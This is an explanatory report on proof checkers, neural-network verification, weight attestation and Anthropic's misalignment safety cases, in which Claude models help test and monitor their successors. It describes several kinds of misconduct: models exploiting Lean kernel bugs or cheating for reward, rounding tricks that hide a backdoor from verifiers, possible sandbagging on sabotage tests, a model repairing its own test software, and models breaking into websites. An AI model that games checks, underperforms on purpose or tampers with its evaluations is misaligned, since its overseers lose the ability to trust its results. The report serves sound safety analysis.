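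Lean Kernel Arena's record of the Collatz bug, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, has 19 entries. Fifteen reject the false proof, one declines the test and one crashes. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel, which the site keeps for comparison, and an entry called "parse-only". But the 19 entries are not all independent. Three are versions of the official kernel, and names such as "still-nanoda" suggest that others descend from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes even Lean4Lean as "not really an independent implementation" because its author derived it from the official kernel, which is also why it had the Collatz bug.

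Checking a proof twice with the same kernel can miss an error that a different kernel would catch. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a false proof based on the first of OpenAI's three bugs. When an affected kernel rechecked the exported file, it derived the same faulty rule again and found that everything matched. Most kernels that derive the rule independently reject the file, but two unrelated checkers still accept it.

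The current official kernel gives the right answer on all 247 tests that have one. Because many of the invalid proofs come from bugs already found and fixed, the result is good evidence that those bugs will not return and much weaker evidence that no others exist.

Verified kernels such as Candle's go further, because a proof of soundness covers inputs that nobody has thought to test. People then no longer have to trust the kernel's code. Lean4Lean does not have a complete proof yet. Inductive types are among the last parts of Lean's logic left to formalize, so the verified part would not have covered the Collatz bug.

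To get around this difficulty, Breitner has been working on a tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler definitions and then checks the translations. It caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first September bug. The long-term aim is to check the translations with a verified kernel for a simpler logic.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, co-creator of Isabelle, thinks the trouble starts with the design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz affair on his blog Machine Logic, he questions why kernels like Lean's have to do so much. Lean's kernel handles inductive types and recursive functions directly. It has to check that each definition makes sense, generate the rules for reasoning about it, and evaluate functions during proofs. A mistake in any of these tasks can make the kernel accept a proof of False.

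Isabelle and HOL Light use a simpler logic, and their kernels have no rules for inductive types. When a user defines one, a program outside the kernel constructs it from more basic objects and proves that it has the expected properties, using only the kernel's ordinary rules. This program can be long and complicated, but a bug in it can't produce a false theorem, because the proof fails and the user gets an error message.

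Paulson connects the large kernels with the habit of storing proofs. Lean and Rocq keep each proof as an object that a separate program can check, which is called the de Bruijn criterion. Isabelle and HOL Light follow the LCF architecture, in which only the kernel can create a theorem and nobody needs to keep the proof. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) presents the LCF architecture as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion and complains that defenders of stored proofs treat the lack of them as a moral failing.

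Paulson makes a strong case for a smaller kernel, but stored proofs make independent checking easier, which mattered in 2026. Because Lean can export its proofs, people could write nanoda and the other checkers without asking Lean's developers to change anything, and those checkers can now recheck Mathlib in minutes. Users of a system without stored proofs can rerun the original source, but that normally means using the same kernel again. Programmers who discussed Paulson's post also pointed out that Lean and Rocq evaluate functions in the kernel because their users want to run the programs they reason about. Paulson doesn't claim that simpler systems are free of bugs, and acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

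### A bet on a false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool human experts. The winner will choose a charity to receive the money. The answer is yes if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it still takes 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. The flaw can be an exploited bug in Lean or a subtle error in what the theorem states.

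The specialist betting on yes also works in computer security. AI companies have strong reasons to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and such training rewards a model as much for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem. Models trained on automatic rewards have repeatedly learned to cheat. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models found Lean's bugs only because someone asked them to look, or found some while cheating during training. The specialist also expects some exploits to be too subtle for people to notice, perhaps because they depend on the physical behavior of computer chips.

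The bettor who chose "no" writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and agrees that people will find more bugs and that models will exploit them. But exploits are fragile. Writing out the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. A program that interferes with how Lean reads a file has to use certain distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. Reviewers can also load comparator's data file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it thoroughly without running any of the attacker's code.

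The two bettors are mostly arguing about different stages. The first makes a good case that a false proof will get past the checkers, and the second makes a good case that people who already suspect a proof can find out what is wrong with it. The size of the proof could decide the bet. The Lean programmer concedes that a small exploit would be much harder to find in a very large body of code, and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean.

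The Lean programmer also admits to having thought less about errors in the theorem's statement, and these may be the more likely cause of failure. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was suspicious from the start, and reviewers, including Claude, found the cheat. A slightly wrong definition in a long proof of an expected result would attract much less attention, and another checker wouldn't catch it because the proof itself would be valid.

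## What can be proved about a model after its weights change

Once training has fixed a neural network's weights, the network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and people can prove theorems about it, even though it contains no plan that they can read. People mostly use proof checkers such as Lean's for mathematics and for programs written to follow a plan.

A typical theorem has the form

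for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *N*(*x*) lies in a set *Y*.

For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a cat by at most 1% in each pixel, and *Y* every output that gives "cat" the highest score. Researchers often test their tools on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation, and the properties restrict the advice it may give.

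These networks always finish after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying them. In principle, a verifier can answer every such question correctly. But answering them is NP-hard, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Bounding and splitting

Many networks consist mainly of units that compute ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input and two such units,

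*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 0.5 · ReLU(*x* − 1),

and suppose that the specification requires *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* from 0 to 2.

A verifier starts by working out bounds, one layer at a time. If *x* is between 0 and 2, then ReLU(*x*) is also between 0 and 2. Since *x* − 1 is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least

0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5,

which is too low to prove the property. The bound is pessimistic because it combines ReLU(*x*) = 0, which requires *x* = 0, with ReLU(*x* − 1) = 1, which requires *x* = 2. The Linux eBPF verifier rejects safe programs for the same reason, when it loses track of how two quantities are related.

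The verifier now splits the problem at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on. From 0 to 1 that unit gives 0, so *f*(*x*) = *x*. From 1 to 2 both units are on, so

*f*(*x*) = *x* − 0.5(*x* − 1) = 0.5 + 0.5*x*.

Each piece is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one of its ends. The lowest values are 0 and 1, and the property holds.

Verifiers for larger networks use a method called branch and bound, which alternates between two steps. They estimate the output with straight-line bounds, and where the estimate is too loose, they pick a unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Once they have split every undecided unit, the answer is exact, but *n* undecided units can lead to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good rules for choosing the next unit usually keep the number far below that.

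### Reusing a proof after an update

If an update changes the weight 0.5 in the example, the first piece stays the same and the second becomes a different straight line.

| New weight | *f*(*x*) from 1 to 2 | Lowest value there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.5 + 0.5*x* | 1, at *x* = 1 | Proved |
| 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5*x* | 0.5, at *x* = 2 | Proved with the same split |
| 2.5 | 2.5 − 1.5*x* | −0.5, at *x* = 2 | Fails, and *x* = 2 is a counterexample |

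The split at *x* = 1 is still useful after the update, but the verifier has to recompute the bounds. The size of the change is a poor guide to whether the property still holds. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 preserves the property, but an equally large change from 1.5 to 2.5 breaks it.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool based on this idea. IVAN records the tree of splits from the proof about the old network and starts from that tree when it verifies the new one. It also removes splits that helped little in the first proof. In the paper's small example, a fresh proof about the updated network takes nine rounds of bounding. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and also pruning it reduces this to three.

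IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying the updated network from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. The best single case was 43 times as fast. IVAN is meant for updates that keep the network's architecture, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights with fewer digits. Ugare and colleagues also prove that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the old and new trees are identical.

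Reusing a tree adds nothing to the trusted computing base. The verifier uses the tree only to choose where to split, so a bad tree can waste time but cannot make a false property pass.

The gains look smaller next to exponential growth. If every extra split doubles the work, a fourfold speed-up allows two more splits in the same time. Later research has not changed this much. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the old verdict on each case where it still holds, but warns that a large enough update leaves few verdicts to reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) says the systematic use of such methods on neural networks is still limited. Its own method reuses work across different questions about one fixed network, which doesn't help when the network is updated.

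### Proofs that rounding can defeat

A proof about the new weights is only as reliable as the verifier that found it. Network verifiers are large programs built for speed, and they have ordinary bugs. Their proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while both the verifier and the deployed network round their calculations, a weakness that proof assistants mostly avoid.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses rounding error to fool MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. The attacker's network contains a unit that adds up ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 2⁵⁴. The exact sum is 1, but a computer that adds the 1 to ω first rounds the 1 away and gets 0. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, so the unit works. MIPVerify's solver added the numbers in another order and therefore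 treated the unit as always off.

MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of weights that Zombori and colleagues tried, with each of three solvers. They then exploited this error to hide a back door in a network that reads handwritten digits. The new network passed verification just as the original had, but anyone who slightly brightened the top left pixel could trigger whatever behavior the attacker had chosen. The attack uses a weight of 2⁵⁴, which is easy to notice, so they also showed how to replace it with ordinary-looking weights across 20 or 50 layers that multiply to the same value. Adding a little noise to the weights defeats this attack, though they expected other attacks to follow.

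A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Attila Szász and two members of the earlier team, shows that the result a machine computes can still fall outside those bounds. Slides from the car-parts maker Continental (2026) illustrate the problem with the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2 for both bounds. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding and gets 2⁵³, which is outside the bounds.

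A network can detect where it is running by using a sum whose result depends on how it is computed. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. An attacker can therefore build a network that behaves well under the conditions the verifier assumes and badly on the customer's chips. All the verifiers that Szász and his co-workers tested were vulnerable. The slides announce a new verifier that allows for every order of addition.

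These attacks are deliberate, and ordinary training rarely produces a network so sensitive to rounding. They matter most when the builder of the update has a reason to deceive the verifier. For an honest developer, rounding is mainly a risk to properties that hold by a very small margin.

The fault in the safety argument is its identity premise, because the network the verifier checked differs slightly from the one the developer installs. One response is to verify the program that carries out the calculation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs in C for this purpose, ranging from single units to whole networks, each with a known correct verdict. Another response, suggested in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), is to use networks whose arithmetic involves no rounding.

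### Testing the verifiers

Researchers enter their verifiers in a yearly competition called VNN-COMP. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. When two verifiers disagree, the organizers run the network on the counterexample from the one that reports a violation, and they accept its answer if the counterexample works.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one incorrect answer. The other seven tools gave between 1 and 955. These counts overstate unsoundness because they include violations reported without a working counterexample. A bug of this kind contributed to the poor result of the tool with 955 incorrect answers.

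The counts may also miss some unsoundness. If a tool wrongly "proves" a property and no competitor finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed. Two of the benchmarks address this. Edoardo Manino's encodes logic puzzles as networks, so the right answers are known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to make mistakes on a few chosen inputs and to behave well almost everywhere else. Its original collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which the usual quick searches are unlikely to find. A verifier that claims to prove a property with a planted counterexample must be wrong. As with the Lean Kernel Arena, passing such tests is evidence only about the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

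Vibecheck, a verifier that its makers produced in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 problems and is not listed among the tools that gave incorrect answers. If developers used such a verifier on networks that the same AI model had helped to build, one misunderstanding could affect both the verifier and the networks.

### Certificates for network proofs

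The remedy from proof-carrying code, which is to supply a proof that others can check, also works here. A counterexample is its own certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. Proving to others that no counterexample exists is harder. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Omri Isac and his co-workers modified the verifier Marabou to produce such proofs in a form that a simple program can check.

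The updated network with the weight 1.5 shows what the checker does. Write *y* for the output, and suppose that some *x* between 1 and 2 violates the property. Then three statements are true:

- *y* + 0.5*x* − 1.5 = 0, because that is what the network computes
- 2 − *x* ≥ 0, because *x* is in the region
- −*y* > 0, because the property fails

Multiplying the second condition by 0.5 and adding all three gives a total that must be greater than 0. But *x* and *y* cancel, leaving −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so no such *x* exists. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1, 0.5 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like these is contradictory. Finding them can require a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

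A full certificate contains the tree of splits and a list of multipliers for every final case, so an update needs a new certificate even if the old tree still works. The proof for this piece relied on *x* being at least 1 when the weight was 0.5, but it relies on *x* being at most 2 when the weight is 1.5.

Isac and his colleagues tested Marabou on ACAS Xu. Writing the proofs added little to the running time, and the checker failed on only 77 of the final cases. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, so people still have to trust that step.

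They also had to trust the checker. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved that if the multipliers for a case pass the check, that case is impossible. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles the splits, but left a proof of the whole checker for later.

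Exactness makes the checker slower, and Desmartin and colleagues report a trade-off between its reliability and the size of the proofs it can handle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the size of a certificate depends on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. The organizers of VNN-COMP call mandatory certificates a longer-term goal.

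Even a perfect checker would only establish a theorem about the network in exact real-number arithmetic. Deployed networks use rounded arithmetic, so the attacks that exploit the difference would still work.

### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and a language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times as large. Memory is one limit, because standard tools need all the weights and bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods from training large models to spread the weights and bounds over several processors. More memory lets a verifier load a larger network but doesn't reduce the number of cases it must check.

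Comparing sizes makes the verifiers look more capable than they are, because their proofs cover only small regions of possible inputs. In one test for the 2026 competition, the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and ran out of time on 2,994. The best of these networks classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter the answer for 66%.

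The nearest comparable work on language models uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to establish that GPT-2 will predict the same next word, or fragment of a word, when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. At the paper's main setting, the method certified 40% of the inputs. It estimates an error and doubles it for safety. The factor of two comes from experiments, so the certificates rest on test evidence, despite their name. Multiplying by 1.5 instead gave more certificates, but some were wrong. With the factor of two, the paper found no wrong certificates on 150 inputs, each tried at three sizes of change. If the inputs were independent, a method with a true error rate of 2% would still produce that result about one time in 20.

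Verifiers would need to become vastly more powerful to handle a frontier model, and AI-written tools such as Vibecheck may speed this up. But someone would still have to state the property to be proved, and in the competition benchmark safeNLP, even a modest property is far from what people want. One of the benchmark's networks is supposed to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's makers took such questions, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and had a language model turn each version into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier then tries to prove that the network, which has only about 4,000 weights, gives the right label everywhere in the box.

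A proof of this does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it may cover many points that correspond to no sentence. The proof also leaves out the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and another language model wrote some of the rewordings. Recognizing a question is also far simpler than answering it honestly. For a general assistant, the specification would have to define harm for every possible conversation, including what the user does afterwards. Nobody has written such a definition, so no verifier could check it, however fast.

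### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a three-part plan in 2024 for working towards AI with guaranteed safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that can be checked against the world model and the specification.

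In one version of the plan, a powerful but untrusted model designs a controller for a limited task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and produces a proof that the controller meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof before the controller may act. The model has the same role as the code producer in proof-carrying code, so updating its weights does not weaken the guarantee. The plan does not require anyone to prove that a frontier model's weights are safe. ARIA, a British research agency, began a £59 million programme along these lines.

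Critics doubt the world model most of all. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that its bearing on the physical world depends on the accuracy of the model and its input measurements. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equations that predict whether a new DNA sequence will harm people or how a crowd will react to a message. People most want guarantees against these last two kinds of threat.

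Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it cautiously allows for a range of possibilities, as a bridge engineer does with wind. This works where people know which quantities matter and can bound them. Widening the ranges doesn't help if the model leaves out an entire way of causing harm, such as persuading an operator to switch off the gatekeeper. The method therefore suits an update to a grid controller but so far offers little for an update to a general assistant.

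*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes a similarly limited approach. It leaves the language model unverified and uses Lean to check certificates for the ordinary calculations around it. Each certificate may rely on only three standard axioms unless it lists other assumptions, such as trust in a person's or a model's judgement.

### Using explanations to shorten proofs

Another approach to proof draws on interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network's weights produce its behavior. In 2024 Jason Gross and his co-workers asked whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They trained 151 very small language models to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often each model was right.

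The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. This takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and would be hopeless for a real language model. An explanation, such as that the model pays most attention to the largest number, lets a proof cover many lists at once. Gross and his co-workers found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave better bounds. The main difficulty they found is that no explanation accounts for every weight, so the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation treats as noise, and these worst cases add up.

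Later work has reached larger models, but only one part at a time. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, turns explanations of parts of a language model into statements that a solver can check, for a particular behavior and a finite set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to make a model's internal activity readable. They use a verifier to bound how much a stand-in can differ from the part of GPT-2 it represents when the input is reworded. The original stand-ins could differ greatly, especially in later layers. Retraining one stand-in using the verifier's bounds reduced its proven maximum error by about 90%.

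The readable description was still fragile. The verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features in that stand-in that they would stay among the most active under rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. They hope to prove facts about each layer separately and combine them into a proof about the whole model. This requires the outputs proved possible for each layer to fall within the inputs assumed for the next, but the regions they can handle are still too small, by a factor of five in one layer.

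An explanation is also specific to one set of weights. After an update, a developer could try starting from the old explanation, as IVAN does with an old tree, but would have to prove the bounds again.

### Which weights are running

Some forms of evidence about weights are already practical or close to it, and developers sometimes describe them in terms of safety. This evidence supports only the claim that the installed version is the one somebody checked.

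| Method | What it can establish | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier | The earlier record |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file | The key holder |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded these weights and this code | The chip's maker, and its resistance to tampering |
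| Cryptographic proof of inference | A given output came from these weights and this input | The proof system, and its description of the network |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The weights came from a stated procedure and dataset | The same, and the dataset |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. In hardware attestation, a chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key its maker built in, so someone elsewhere can check it.

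Proofs of inference let a customer check that a company ran the promised model, without seeing its weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer. Checking a proof for a 12-layer model took 41 seconds, or 4 seconds on 12 processor threads. That model was narrower than GPT-2, and the paper projects about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads, for a model of GPT-2's width. Both projected times are far longer than GPT-2 needs to produce the output. Proofs of training require much more computation because they must cover every step of the training run.

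Rounding is a problem here too, since two machines may both run the same weights correctly and get slightly different results. *TAO* (2025) therefore accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operation. If two parties disagree, a procedure narrows the dispute to one operation, which takes little computation to check. This needs no special hardware, but the check is weaker than requiring an exact match because each tolerance is based partly on measurements of typical errors.

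A safety case needs this evidence because a developer could otherwise test one set of weights and install another. The evidence should also cover the tools, memory and guardrails around the model. But none of these methods tests the model's behavior. The digit reader with the hidden back door could have a matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate attestation, and a cryptographic proof would correctly confirm every output it gave when somebody brightened the top left pixel.

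## AI models that help to evaluate their successors

A hash or an attestation can show which weights are running, but a developer has to test a model to learn how it behaves. AI models now do much of this testing. Some come from the same family as the model under test, and in one documented case a model repaired the software that was testing it.

Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 wrote a pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4 about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Bowman (2025) recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the test results for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic published a few days later,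 argues from those results that the risk of the model's own actions leading to catastrophe is "very low but not negligible".

### The evidence for a new model

The case for Opus 4.6 had four main parts, and AI models contributed to nearly all of it. Capability tests measured whether the model could do certain dangerous things, whatever its aims. Behavioral audits tested it for harmful conduct in invented situations. Internal monitoring gave staff a chance to catch what the audits had missed, and experience with earlier models gave them a rough idea of what to expect.

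| Evidence | What it is supposed to show | What AI models did |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can't do certain dangerous things | Opus 4.6 debugged test software and analyzed results |
| Staff survey | The model can't replace a junior researcher | Nothing |
| Review of training tasks | Training did not reward the pursuit of power | Opus 4.5 scored the tasks |
| Behavioral audit | The model has no dangerous aims | Opus 4.5 and earlier models ran or scored tests |
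| Internal monitoring | Staff would notice sabotage | Opus 4.5 read a sample of the model's work and reviewed code changes |
| Experience with earlier models | Similar models have behaved well | Similar monitors supplied part of the record |

In the automated behavioral audit, a Claude model acts as the investigator, inventing a scenario and writing the messages and tool results that the tested model sees. A Claude model then scores the conversation. The audit covers thousands of conversations, far more than Anthropic's researchers could read.

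### What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4.6

In section 1.2.4.4 of the system card, on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic reports that staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze the results and fix problems. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It adds that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

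Opus 4.6 was therefore helping to maintain its own verifier. Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking that this posed no significant risk:

- models trained under its current standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals
- it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6

A coherent goal here means one that the model would pursue across many different situations while trying to hide it. Neither reason covers honest mistakes. For example, the test software might crash on some conversations, and the model might fix this by making the software skip them. If the worst conversations were also the most likely to cause a crash, the measured rate of harmful behavior would fall, even though nobody intended to hide anything. The reasons also don't cover a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Anthropic treats that possibility separately in its risk report and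 admits that its case there is weaker.

### How much the clean results are worth

The lack of evidence against Opus 4.6 is reassuring only if the tests would have found something. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 1% chance that a model has dangerous goals. Suppose also that an honest audit would expose such a model 90% of the time and would never accuse a safe one. After a clean result, the chance of dangerous goals is

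(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. If half of all models with dangerous goals would manage to corrupt the audit, the audit's miss rate rises from 10% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, and the chance after a clean result is about 0.55%. If all of them would manage it, the chance stays at 1%, and the audit has told the developer nothing.

These invented numbers show how Anthropic's two reasons fit together. The argument from training gives the 1%. The argument from clean results can lower it, but how far depends on whether a misaligned model could have tampered with the tests, which is the question Anthropic was trying to answer.

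The dependence is only partial. Section 1.2.4.4 mentions infrastructure for measuring capabilities, while the evidence about goals came mostly from the alignment assessment. Anthropic doesn't specify which tests the model debugged. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested the model, Anthropic's staff reported odd behavior they noticed in daily use, and its interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model's internal activity. Tampering with Anthropic's test software would therefore not have affected all of the evidence.

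Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 lacked the skill to hide dangerous goals. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% of the time when it worked without written reasoning. But a model that wanted to seem harmless could fail such a test on purpose. Anthropic concedes that deliberate failure is harder to rule out for sabotage tests than for coding or mathematics, but considers it unlikely because of what it expects from training. It also notes that a model graded the SHADE-Arena transcripts and that people checked only "a small handful" of them. So the evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't have tampered with the tests depends on the argument from training.

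### The argument from training

None of the support for the argument from training depends on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired. It does depend on earlier Claude models.

First, Anthropic had seen no warning signs in those models. Opus 4.5 was similar to Opus 4.6 in training and ability, and many people had used it for important work. Anthropic acknowledges that this argument works only when a similar and not much weaker model has already been in use. A model that deliberately behaved well until it had a better opportunity to misbehave would also show no warning signs, though Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that current models would do this without earlier failures revealing it.

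In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic also believed that the tasks it used were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. It had no exact definition of "narrow", so it gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for this danger. The grader failed to run on a few tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic's belief about its training therefore rests partly on a test in which an AI model was the verifier.

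Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models and found it difficult to make the misalignment consistent or subtle. One model misbehaved only in some settings, and several readily admitted to lying. Most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6.

The result is a chain of trust much like the one in bootstrapping. Opus 4.5 graded Opus 4.6, and its good record is part of the reason for trusting those grades. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 also learned from transcripts written by earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. A flaw could pass from one model to the next, and a grader from the same lineage might not recognize it.

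People can check a model's grading of its successor by reading the transcripts themselves. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours doing this for the most important tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, and found few important cases that the graders had missed. This is the best evidence that the graders were reliable, but reading a sample reveals common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If a grader wrongly clears one transcript in 100, a person who reads 300 random transcripts has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no such error. If it wrongly clears one in 10,000, that chance is about 97%.

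Anthropic's report also covers the risk that Opus 4.6 could leave weaknesses in the company's code for a successor to use, or add harmful examples to a successor's training data. Anthropic considers both unlikely. For the training data, its main reason is that it found no sign that Opus 4.6 had a motive, though it also relies on filters and spot-checks.

### What the later reports changed

Anthropic's confidence in its own processes fell during 2026. In an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors did not make the model significantly dangerous, but that the same rigor would not be enough for more capable models. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

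The next company-wide risk report, in August, had 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic formalized only the part about misalignment and treated its other two threats, automated research and chemical or biological weapons, less formally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through that part claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, it estimates

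risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

The first of the report's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as scheming without leaving traces in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of the other claims fail too. One error could therefore make several factors in the formula too low at once, as in a common-cause failure. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize and manipulate.

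Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that weaken the February argument from training. In February it wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. By August it had discovered that the reasoning had accidentally been visible during grading in an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Filters meant to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive models out of the training data had also failed unnoticed for several model generations. Anthropic now suspects that all its production models with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 learned from some of these transcripts.

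None of this shows that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. But the February argument was about models trained under "current standard practices", and Anthropic did not fully know what its practices were.

In 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs, models had internet access that the company had not intended to give them, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed the problem only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests. A broken test can go unnoticed for a long time even when no model is trying to hide the fault.

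In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the rating and attributes it to increased uncertainty after those incidents. thezvi considers even "low" too generous and points out that Anthropic still thought its arguments would probably support "very low".

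By August, Anthropic was relying more on its models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were monitoring the company's internal use of AI, and a Mythos model had taken over scoring training tasks. The monitoring system raised so many false alarms that a second stage had to filter them, leaving researchers about 50 cases a week to read. The filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the measured cases it also discarded most of the real problems. In February, a person had to review every change to Anthropic's shared code. By August, Opus 4.8 was reviewing changes, and thezvi infers that people no longer did most of these reviews.

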